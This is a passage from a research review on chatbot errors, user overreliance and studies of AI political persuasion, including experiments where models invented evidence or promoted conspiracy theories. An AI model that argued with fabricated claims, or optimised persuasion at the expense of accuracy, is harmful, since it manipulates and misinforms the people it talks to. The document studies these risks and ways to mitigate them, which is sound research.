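The number of false beliefs also depends on how much people use chatbots. If the share of people using them grew in line with the Reuters Institute's figures, from 24% to 38%, and each user asked as many questions as before, people would believe about 5.7 errors for every five they believed before, despite the lower rate per answer. Newspapers, friends and search results are sometimes wrong too, so whether that is a loss depends on where the new users got their information before.

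To test whether people check a chatbot's answers less often when it is more accurate, researchers would need to give people chatbots of different accuracy for long enough to learn the difference, and record how often they check. The experiments described here don't do this, but several support parts of the argument.

People seem to check less when they have an AI answer. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Yazan and colleagues, people who had access to AI while answering medical questions looked things up less often and got fewer questions right than people without it. In a survey of office and other knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more.

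Accurate answers can also raise trust, but only if people find out that the answers were accurate. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, among people who saw a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale for those who learned that the answer was right and fell by 1.42 for those who learned that it was wrong. One discovered mistake lowered trust about three times as much as one confirmed right answer raised it. If those changes added up over time, trust would grow whenever more than about 76% of the answers that people got feedback on were right. The best chatbots easily exceed that on everyday questions. But each participant saw only one answer, so nobody knows whether trust builds up this way.

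In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, however, people whose first answer from the chatbot was right were, if anything, more likely to visit websites afterward, though that difference could be due to chance. Participants also got no feedback, so they had no way to learn how accurate the chatbot was.

Users could also catch a smaller share of errors even if they check as often as before. As chatbots stop making obvious mistakes, the ones that remain are more likely to involve conflicting sources or an easily missed detail in the question.

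It is reasonable for people to check somewhat less when chatbots make fewer errors. Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches half of the errors. If 10% of answers are wrong, a user spends 40 minutes checking, on average, for each error they catch. If 4% are wrong, it takes 100 minutes. That is still worthwhile for drug doses, but not for film release dates. The danger is that people check everything less, including answers where an error would do harm.

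### What helps, and what it costs

Developers can add features that encourage people to check answers or help them decide what to doubt. The table compares the main ones. The results come from the experiments above and from studies reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues and by Warren and colleagues.

| Feature | Measured effect | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| General warning that AI makes mistakes | No clear change in behaviour | Almost none, but it may give false reassurance to the developer |
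| Stated confidence | "High" instead of "low" raised rated accuracy by 0.15 points out of 5 | Misleads people when the model is confidently wrong |
| Source links | Less reliance on wrong answers | Opening them takes time, and unopened links raise trust even if they are irrelevant |
| Highlighting of uncertain passages | Less overreliance in some tests | People also reject more right answers |
| Button to check the answer | Less trust in false claims among those who click | An extra step, with an unknown effect on right answers |
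| Description of where the AI tends to fail | Better detection of errors in three kinds of task | Someone has to know where it fails |

The easiest measure to add, a standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, is the least effective. Kıyak and colleagues gave medical students ChatGPT's diagnostic advice with or without this warning, and it made no difference to how the students used the advice. Liao and Sundar found the same for the warning icon. Because the standard warning appears under every answer, it gives people no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

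Source links have better evidence behind them, despite the result with random citations. In a large experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), links reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a link makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may just make it feel complete. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted chatbots to show the exact passage they had used, which would make checking even easier.

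It is hard to show a chatbot's confidence well because people disagree about what it means. Some of Warren and colleagues' eight interviewees took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant 85% of the answer was accurate or came from the cited source. One believed high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked its answer, which would give users a reason not to check it themselves. Most interviewees preferred percentages to words, but in the experiment percentages produced the lowest trust, slightly below "high" and "low" labels.

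Warren and colleagues compared six displays, including one with no indicator, and found that no two differed by more than about 0.2 standard deviations on any measure. Learning whether the answer was right changed people's trust by almost ten times as much. Getting people to check whether an answer is right is therefore more promising than fine-tuning the indicators.

In a study of 400 people, Bo and colleagues tested three ways to reduce overreliance on AI: highlighting, a disclaimer, and advice that left readers to work out the answer themselves. Participants answered logic questions from law school admission tests and estimated numbers from pictures. Each measure reduced overreliance in at least some cases, but the measures generally didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the AI. In some groups, people became more confident after making a poor decision.

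Rejecting every answer that a highlighter flags as doubtful means losing more right answers as chatbots improve, because there are more right answers to lose. Suppose a chatbot gets four answers in a hundred wrong, and the highlighter flags three of them along with ten of the 96 right ones. Someone who rejects all 13 flagged answers avoids three errors but loses ten right answers. If they look up the flagged answers instead, they can catch the same three errors and keep the ten right answers, provided the sources are clear.

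## Political persuasion by chatbots that make factual errors

A chatbot that gets facts wrong can still change people's minds about politics. In three British experiments, language models told to argue for a position moved opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, although about 19% of their factual claims were inaccurate. Most of the changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The most likely explanation is that people respond to the number of factual claims they are given, whether or not the claims are true, and a model that has to make many claims gets more of them wrong.

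### The British experiments

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published the experiments in *Science* in December 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They tested 19 language models on 707 political issues and checked 466,769 claims. They report 76,977 participants, but only 42,357 different people took part, many of them more than once.

Each participant rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, then chatted with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position. They had to exchange two to ten rounds of messages, and the average conversation lasted seven rounds and nine minutes. Participants then rated the same statements again.

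The persuasion effect is the difference between these final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. If the chatbot group averages 60 and the control group 50, the effect is 10 points. That could come from many people moving a little or a few people moving a lot, so it doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides.

To measure accuracy, the researchers used GPT-4o to pick out every checkable claim. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. Professional fact-checkers rated a sample, and their scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the model's. This is good evidence that the model can tell more accurate claims from less accurate ones, but weaker evidence for the 19% figure, because a grader that scored every claim ten points too low would have the same correlation.

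A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved people's opinions by 10.5 points, and one with xAI's Grok-3 moved them by 9.1. The most persuasive unmodified model, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved them by 11.8. Part of the effect came from the conversation itself, since people who only read a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved by 6.9 points.

Some of the effect lasted. A month later, people who had talked with GPT-4o still showed 36% to 42% of the original shift.

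### What made the chatbots more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues report that further training raised persuasion by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%. In the more successful training method, the model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion, picked the one it rated most persuasive. For two freely available Llama models, this added 2.3 points to a starting effect of 7.3, an increase of about a third. It helped the big companies' own models much less, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

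The 27% comes from comparing two prompts. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, while models told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some techniques borrowed from human campaigners, such as drawing out people's views before arguing and appealing to their moral values, did worse than the basic prompt.

Two widely feared advantages had smaller effects. Giving the model personal information about the participant added about 0.4 points. Using ten times as much computing power in pretraining added about 1.6 points, less than half the 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released seven months apart.

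The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims a model made. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when given the facts-and-evidence prompt, and fewer than ten when given other prompts. Differences in the number of claims accounted for about 44% of the variation in persuasion that the experiments produced, and for 75% among models whose developers had trained them for release.

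These figures don't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. The researchers assigned the prompts at random, but a prompt that asks for evidence also changes the length and tone of the messages. With only eight prompts, the estimated correlation of 0.77 was also very uncertain, and the true value could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99.

### The cost in accuracy

Results varied widely between models and prompts around the 19% average. The table gives the share of claims rated accurate for the two most persuasive models.

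| | Facts-and-evidence prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The prompt that asked for facts therefore produced a larger share of false claims, but also more true ones. At 25 claims and 62% accuracy, GPT-4o gave a person about 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones. At ten claims and 78% accuracy, it would have given them about eight accurate claims and two inaccurate ones.

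GPT-4.5's accuracy with the same prompt differed by 16 points between the two experiments, a larger difference than changing the prompt made within either experiment. Comparisons within an experiment are therefore more reliable than a single accuracy figure for a model.

These error rates are far above the 0.8% of claims that OpenAI found wrong for GPT-5.2 with search on. GPT-5.2 is newer, and the tasks also differ, since a model told to defend a position has to find facts that support it instead of just answering a question correctly.

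Other ways of changing the models had less consistent results:

| Change | Persuasion, in points | Claims rated accurate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Second model picks the reply (Llama) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on the most persuasive earlier conversations (Llama) | +0.3, could be chance | +4.9 |

Gains in persuasion often came with losses in accuracy, but not always. Picking the most persuasive reply lowered accuracy by about one percentage point for each point of persuasion gained, while the change in GPT-4o lowered it by more than three. Training on persuasive conversations improved accuracy and left persuasion about the same. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same conversational training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate.

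The researchers also estimated how much a campaign could persuade people by combining the most effective model, training and prompt. The effect was 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the comparison conversations. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

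### Whether the false claims do the persuading

This trade-off has two possible explanations. False claims may persuade better than true ones, because a model that can invent evidence isn't limited to the evidence that exists. Or the number of claims may explain both the persuasion and the errors. A model asked for 25 facts may run out of well-established ones and start guessing, as models do with obscure birthdays, while the listener is impressed by how much it seems to know.

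The difference affects whether better models will solve the problem. A more accurate chatbot should be less persuasive if false claims are especially persuasive, but it could be just as persuasive with true claims if persuasion depends on the number of claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they told the largest Llama model to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points compared with the ordinary facts-and-evidence prompt, but its persuasion effect fell by 0.7 points, which could be chance.

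This is a weak test of whether false claims persuade more than true ones, because the share of claims that were false rose by only 2.5 percentage points. If the model made 20 claims per conversation, that is half an extra false claim on average. Suppose a false claim added 0.6 points of persuasion and a true one 0.3. Swapping half a claim would then add 0.15 points, while the margin of error in this comparison was about one point either way. The experiment could therefore have missed a large advantage for false claims.

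The second test used all the experimental conditions. The researchers estimated the average change in opinion from an equation of the form

change = *a* + *b* × (all claims) + *c* × (inaccurate claims)

Here a true claim adds *b* and a false one adds *b* + *c*. If false claims were more persuasive than true ones, *c* would be positive. It was not significantly positive in any of the three experiments, which counts against the first reading. However, conditions with many claims also tended to have many inaccurate ones, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

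A value of *c* near zero would mean that a false claim persuades about as well as a true one. False claims would have no effect only if *c* cancelled out *b*. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the errors are more likely a byproduct of persuasion than its cause, which seems right as an explanation of why accuracy fell. But the errors could still have done harm, since listeners may have believed them.

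An experiment on factual questions had a similar result. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a model argued for either the right or the wrong answer to puzzles in subjects such as physics and probability. The model was more persuasive when arguing for the right answer only when people were already very confident in their own answer. The puzzles were hard and had little to do with politics, so the result may not fully apply to political claims. But the experiment directly compares arguments for true and false positions, which the British experiments don't.

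In a stronger test, researchers would give people the same number of political claims and randomly vary how many were false. They would be deliberately misinforming some participants, so they would have to correct the false claims afterward.

### Arguing for candidates in three elections

People might be harder to persuade about a presidential candidate than about an unfamiliar policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The study had 2,306 American participants, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, and about 1,500 in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, according to Scientific American. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. The chatbot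 was told to be respectful and stick to facts.

*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale after about six minutes. The chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved Harris supporters a little over two points towards him, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. In Canada and Poland, the shifts averaged about ten points.

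The researchers also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. The table shows how much more likely people were to name a candidate after talking to that candidate's chatbot than after talking to the rival's. For Canada and Poland, the results are for chatbots with the standard instructions. The last column shows how many points lower the conservative candidate's chatbot scored than the rival's on a 100-point accuracy scale. The Canadian figure in that column is calculated from the published estimates.

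| | More liberal candidate | More conservative candidate | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris, +3.1 percentage points | Trump, +2.2 | 22.5 points |
| Canada | Carney, +8.4 | Poilievre, +9.8 | About 2 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski, +9.5 | Nawrocki, +6.3 | 6.3 |

The chatbot arguing for the more conservative candidate was less accurate in all three countries, but only the American gap was large. The estimates imply that this gap shrank from about 35 points in the chatbots' first messages to about 9 in their fourth, mostly because the pro-Trump chatbot became more accurate.

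Lin and colleagues also had 12 other models write opening messages to 400 of the participants, and the pro-Trump messages were again less accurate, so the American gap wasn't specific to one model. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the study, describe this as a problem with support for right-wing positions in general. Three pairs of candidates are weak evidence for such a general claim, particularly since the gap in Canada was so small. Nature Asia (2025) quotes Vargiu and Nai as suggesting that the chatbots exploit imbalances in what models "know". A model trained on text with more false claims in favour of one candidate may well repeat them even when told to be truthful.

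Another possible explanation is political bias in the AI model from Perplexity that scored the messages. Lin and colleagues compared the model with professional fact-checkers on 207 news articles, and it agreed with the fact-checkers more than they agreed with one another. They also asked 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans about the model's verdicts on 80 of the chatbots' messages. For every verdict, the average response leaned towards agreement. That makes strong political bias unlikely, though people who see a verdict before judging for themselves may be inclined to accept it.

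However, messages could also lose points for opinions. One message supporting Trump described how he had raised his fist after being attacked and called this a sign of leadership. The grader confirmed the events but gave the message 80 out of 100, noting that its view of his leadership was subjective. Part of the 22.5-point gap could therefore come from opinions that the grader found harder to support, so the gap doesn't mean that 22.5% more of the claims were false.

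In the United States, the less accurate chatbot was also the less persuasive one, which doesn't fit the idea that false claims persuade better. The comparison is imperfect because the two chatbots had to persuade different voters, and Harris supporters may have been harder to persuade.

The Canadian experiment offers a better comparison because some of its chatbots had instructions to avoid facts and evidence. Among people who talked to the chatbot supporting Pierre Poilievre, the share who said they would vote for him rose by 7.2 percentage points with the standard instructions, but by only 2.5 when the chatbot avoided facts. Its accuracy fell too, from about 80 to about 72 on the 100-point scale. Asking for facts made this chatbot both more persuasive and more accurate, the opposite of what happened with GPT-4o in Britain. For the chatbot supporting Mark Carney, avoiding facts made no significant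 difference to how people said they would vote.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether chatbots could change people's opinions on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. This experiment had about 500 participants and produced the largest shifts of opinion, according to Scientific American. The chatbots' messages had a median accuracy score of 90, with no significant difference between the two sides. People probably had weaker opinions about psychedelics than about Trump, which would explain much of the shift, but the result shows that a chatbot doesn't need to make many errors to be very persuasive.

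### Experiments with newer models

The models in both 2025 studies are now old. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, on ten British policy issues. They gave every model the facts-and-evidence prompt. The models moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with about 8 for elite competitive debaters who had prepared in advance and could earn bonuses.

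This study provides better evidence that the volume of information matters. In some conversations, the researchers limited the AI to messages about as short and slow as the debaters'. Checkable claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, and the persuasion effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of debaters who had received extra coaching. People were randomly assigned to the limited version, so the limit must have caused the drop in persuasion. But the limit also cut the number of words and gave people more time to think, so having fewer claims may not fully explain the drop.

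False claims seem to have contributed about as much to persuasion as true ones. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with AI and some with people, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If only accurate claims persuaded people, the number of accurate claims should have predicted persuasion better than the total did.

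People also failed to notice the errors. Their impression that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were linked as strongly as accurate ones to people's sense that they had learned a lot. This fits the earlier experiments in which people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones by reading them.

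Accuracy varied widely between the newer models. Some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A campaign can therefore use a highly persuasive chatbot without accepting an unusually high error rate, but people's responses don't force it to choose an accurate one.

Another large study casts doubt on how widely facts help chatbots persuade. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people, using messages about two American issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. They compared the British facts-and-evidence prompt with a plain instruction to persuade. Overall, the choice of prompt made no difference. The table shows the rise in the share of people who took the chatbot's side in their second experiment.

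| | Plain prompt | Facts-and-evidence prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 percentage points | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 | 16 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 10 | 14 |

GPT-5's result is unlikely to be a fluke, since GPT-4.1 also did worse with the facts-and-evidence prompt in the first experiment. Conversations were more persuasive when the chatbot urged people to do something, such as sign a petition, but not noticeably so when it relied more on named sources and numbers. GPT-5 urged action unusually often with the plain prompt, which may be why it did so well. The researchers rated how prominent the evidence was rather than counting claims, so the result doesn't directly contradict the British one. But someone using GPT-5 to persuade people on these issues would have had no reason to risk errors by asking for more facts.

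The newest model tested is GPT-5.6 Terra. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) used it with the same facts-and-evidence prompt on 1,500 British adults, for a study of disclosure called *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. Among people who saw no label saying they were talking to an AI, support for the chatbot's position rose by 12.6 points. This isn't directly comparable with earlier effects, because the researchers chose 60 issues on which persuasion had worked well before, and they measured support before and after the conversation without a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The model made about two checkable claims per message, 2.9 times the average in the 2025 British experiments. Part of that increase comes from the prompt, because the earlier average also covers prompts that didn't ask for facts.

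Together, these experiments suggest that chatbots will remain persuasive as they become more accurate. They don't show whether pushing the newest models for facts still makes them less accurate. Testing that would require comparing the same new model's accuracy with and without that pressure. Hackenburg and colleagues made this comparison in 2025, but the 2026 attitude experiments in Britain used only the prompt for facts, and Chen and colleagues analysed persuasive strategies instead of accuracy.

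Even if the newest models have a lower error rate, people may hear more false claims in total. At 5.6 claims per conversation and a 16% error rate, as in the 2025 comparison group, a person hears about 0.9 false claims. At 37 claims and a 5% error rate, they would hear about 1.9. They would also hear about 35 true claims instead of five, so they might come away better informed overall.

Users could also get a one-sided view of an issue. A chatbot that lists 35 true advantages of a policy and none of its disadvantages would get a perfect accuracy score. The accuracy checks in these studies cover individual claims, so they can't detect this kind of misleading argument. A more accurate model may be better at making such arguments.

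### From paid conversations to elections

The researchers paid participants, who had to talk to the chatbot for at least two rounds. Most chose to continue, which suggests that they found the conversation interesting. But they had already agreed to spend time on a survey, whereas a voter who gets a political message from a chatbot can ignore it.

A campaign can gain only so much from a persuasive chatbot if few voters talk to it. If a conversation moves opinions by 10 points but only one voter in a hundred has one, the average opinion of all voters moves by 0.1 points. A less persuasive advertisement that reaches half of the voters could move the average more. Chen and colleagues found that, on immigration, chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. But the video lasted no more than a minute, while the typical conversation had seven turns and more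 than 600 words from the chatbot.

The models also had instructions to persuade, so the results are weak evidence of what happens when someone asks an ordinary chatbot about an election. They are more relevant to campaigns that set up their own chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 study that some campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange text messages with voters. In an election, rival campaigns could do the same, and their effects might partly cancel out, but most of the experiments exposed people to only one side.

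Most of the effect fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The remaining effect is small, but it is evidence that some opinions really changed, since people who only wanted to please the researchers would have had little reason to keep it up for months. The effect of a conversation shortly before an election would have less time to fade.

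Finally, the experiments measured what people said, not how they voted. In the closest thing to a test of real behaviour, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, people gave about 21 pence more on average than a control group, compared with about 7 pence more after talking to a professional fundraiser. But giving away a few pence right after a conversation is much easier than changing one's vote weeks later. When the researchers offered people another £1 about four and a half months afterward, they could no longer detect any effect.

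## Whether distrust of chatbots weakens their persuasion

Few people say they trust chatbots, but experiments mostly don't show that chatbots' mistakes limit how much they persuade. Telling people that a message came from AI, or that AI can be wrong, often made little difference to its influence. Chatbots were less persuasive when people heard that the chatbot was biased against their own party, or learned right after each conversation that it had been wrong. When a chatbot argued for conspiracy theories, telling it to use only accurate claims also made it less persuasive.

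### The argument

The argument is that chatbots persuade less than their fluency would suggest, because people know from experience or by reputation that chatbots often state falsehoods, and people discount claims from sources they know to be unreliable.

Jones and colleagues similarly suggest that if people are good at judging an AI system's competence, short experiments with an unfamiliar chatbot may overestimate its real-life influence, because participants get no chance to learn how reliable it is. But if people come to trust a system as they use it, the same experiments may underestimate its influence.

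People can barely tell whether a chatbot's answer is right, so they are unlikely to catch a mistake and discount the answer because of it. They could still discount everything a chatbot tells them because of its reputation.

Chatbots would still influence people a lot even if people discounted their claims by exactly the right amount for their error rate. Suppose someone thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and then hears it from a source that is right 81% of the time, as the chatbots in the British political experiments were. If the source errs equally often in both directions, the listener should now be 81% sure. That is a shift of 31 points, compared with 50 for a source that was always right, so knowing the exact error rate would cut the effect by a bit over a third. Someone who knew that the chatbot had been instructed to argue for one side should discount its claims further,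 but because of its purpose rather than its mistakes.

Distrust could also reduce persuasion by keeping people away from chatbots. If half of a chatbot's users stop talking to it, its effect on average opinion halves, even though each remaining conversation is as persuasive as before. Experiments that assign people to talk to a chatbot can't measure this.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that a political campaign would spend $48 to $74 to persuade one voter by chatbot, including the cost of getting people to talk to it, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The researchers still thought chatbots posed little threat to democracy at the time, because campaigns could expand traditional methods much more easily. They expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots, and so far use has grown even though trust is low.

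### Labels that say a message came from AI

If people trust AI less as a source, labeling a message as AI-written should make it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Each person read an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers randomly assigned people to be told that an expert AI model wrote the message, that a human policy expert wrote it, or nothing about who wrote it.

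The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. With an AI label, they were about 1 point less persuasive than with a human label, a difference that could be due to chance, and about as persuasive as with no label. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, so the small differences weren't because people ignored the labels.

The experiment can't rule out that an AI label makes messages modestly less persuasive. Within the margin of error, the label could reduce persuasion by up to 2.9 points compared with a human expert label, or about 30% of the average effect, and by up to 1.7 points compared with no label. Older people did respond less to messages labeled as AI than to those labeled as human.

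The experiment is also a limited test of whether errors reduce persuasion. The label described the AI as an expert, and the researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages by hand. People rated the messages as equally accurate whichever label they saw. So the AI label apparently didn't make them suspicious, and the experiment can't show what happens when people think a source is unreliable.

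Labels on images have had clearer effects. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, a warning label on a post with an AI-generated image reduced belief in the post's central claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. It also made people somewhat less willing to share the post. A likely reason is that a photograph serves as evidence that something happened and loses that value if a computer made it, whereas an argument for paying student athletes can be just as good whoever wrote it.

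Some studies have found that text is less persuasive when labeled as AI-written, too. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments to be less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI rather than a human. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political message don't necessarily predict whether it changes their minds. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that Ji and Zhang also found that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this.

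The results for conversations are mixed. The same review describes a study by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief fell more if they thought they were talking to a human. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, by Boissin and colleagues, reports a similar experiment with 955 people that found no significant difference.

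*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes an analysis by Huang and Wang that combined 121 experiments comparing AI and human communicators. Both had similar effects on people's attitudes and behaviour, but AI had less effect on what people said they intended to do. If AI communicators are less persuasive in general, the difference is probably small.

### Warnings about errors and bias

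A warning that AI makes things up should be a better test than a label, because it gives people a reason for distrust. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 Americans. Participants read an article that ChatGPT had written in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. In the second experiment, the article described research that a professor had presented at a conference, but the professor, research and conference were all invented.

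Before reading the article, some people read a passage explaining that AI can reproduce human biases and produce false information. The passage lowered their trust in AI but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence on their views. ChatGPT's standard disclaimer, that it can make mistakes, had no detectable effect on either.

The second experiment came close to finding an effect, though. Its longer warning mentioned fake experts and statistics, and people who read it agreed with the article less by about 0.25 standard deviations. A correction after the article reduced agreement by 0.36, but the difference between these two reductions could be due to chance. Strong warnings may therefore help a little. People who got both the warning and the correction were not significantly more convinced than those who had never read the misleading claims.

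Spearing and colleagues suggest that people didn't know enough about economics to find the flaws. Expecting errors in an article is little help to readers who can't tell which claims are wrong. Criticizing a particular source can work better. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don't believe them!*, discredited sources immediately after people had read misinformation from them. According to Spearing and colleagues, people relied less on the misinformation after learning that the source had a conflict of interest or a poor track record.

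#### When distrust did reduce persuasion

The clearest evidence that distrust can weaken a chatbot's influence concerns political bias. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. The chatbot was told to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. Those who got a stronger version of this message also saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

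On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points without a warning and by 0.86 with the stronger warning, which therefore reduced persuasion by 28%. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. People who had read the stronger warning also wrote more and argued more.

The warning worked much less well when it described bias in general terms and added that AI companies try to correct it. This suggests that the warning worked mainly by accusing the chatbot of favouring the other side. People may resist a chatbot they see as an opponent more than one they see as fallible. Knowing that a chatbot is meant to persuade them may not be enough to make them resist it. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories was about as effective when researchers told people that it would try to change their minds.

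DiGiuseppe and Robison also found that the stronger warning made people less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again, by 0.20 standard deviations. If a warning cut the effect of each conversation by 28% and led one person in ten to stop having them, the total effect would fall by 35% (1 − 0.72 × 0.9). The experiment measured only willingness, so the share of people who would actually stop could be larger or smaller than one in ten.

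In this case, however, distrust helped people keep mistaken beliefs, because they argued back against a chatbot that was giving them the mainstream economic view. The same reaction would help them against a misleading chatbot, but general distrust doesn't help them work out whether a chatbot is misleading them.

### Learning that a chatbot was wrong

A warning is a substitute for experiencing a chatbot's errors firsthand. Jones and colleagues gave people that experience in puzzle experiments. Each participant had five conversations with a chatbot that argued for a particular answer. In the first four, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Only some participants learned the right answer after each conversation. The table shows how often the chatbot then persuaded them.

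| | Chatbot had always been right | Chatbot had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| People didn't learn the right answers | 38% | 48% |

People discount a source they know to be unreliable, but they had to learn from somewhere else that the chatbot was wrong. Without that information, a chatbot that had always been wrong was at least as persuasive as one that had always been right. People also tended to rely heavily on the chatbot at first and to rely on it less only after seeing evidence of mistakes, so they didn't seem to start with much distrust.

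People rarely find out whether the claims in a political argument are true. Someone who hears a false crime statistic from a chatbot may never learn that it was false, or may learn only after forgetting where they heard it. People get feedback more often on practical questions, such as when a shop closes, and chatbots usually get those right. Experience could therefore teach people to trust a chatbot on subjects where they can't check it.

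### Chatbots for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a useful test because most are false, so researchers can compare persuasion towards and away from the truth. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of messages, responding to the person's evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

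A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims from example conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. People who named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, didn't become significantly less likely to believe it, although there were only about two dozen such people.

Distrust weakened the chatbots' persuasion but did not eliminate it. The researchers estimated that people with minimal trust in AI typically moved by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 12 to 17 points for the average participant in the two main experiments.

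These are the original figures. *Science*, which published the study, issued an expression of concern about it in 2026. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190 and still show a drop of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students have reproduced the result twice, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

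#### Arguing for the conspiracy

The same method can also spread conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for or against it. In most of the experiments, the instructions explicitly allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. As in the British experiments, an AI model with web access scored the claims, but here the researchers counted those below 40 out of 100 as false. The table shows how far belief moved in the direction the chatbot argued.

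| | False claims when arguing for the theory | Rise in belief | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 26.5% | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 22.8% | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 5.9% | 4.6 | 11.0 |
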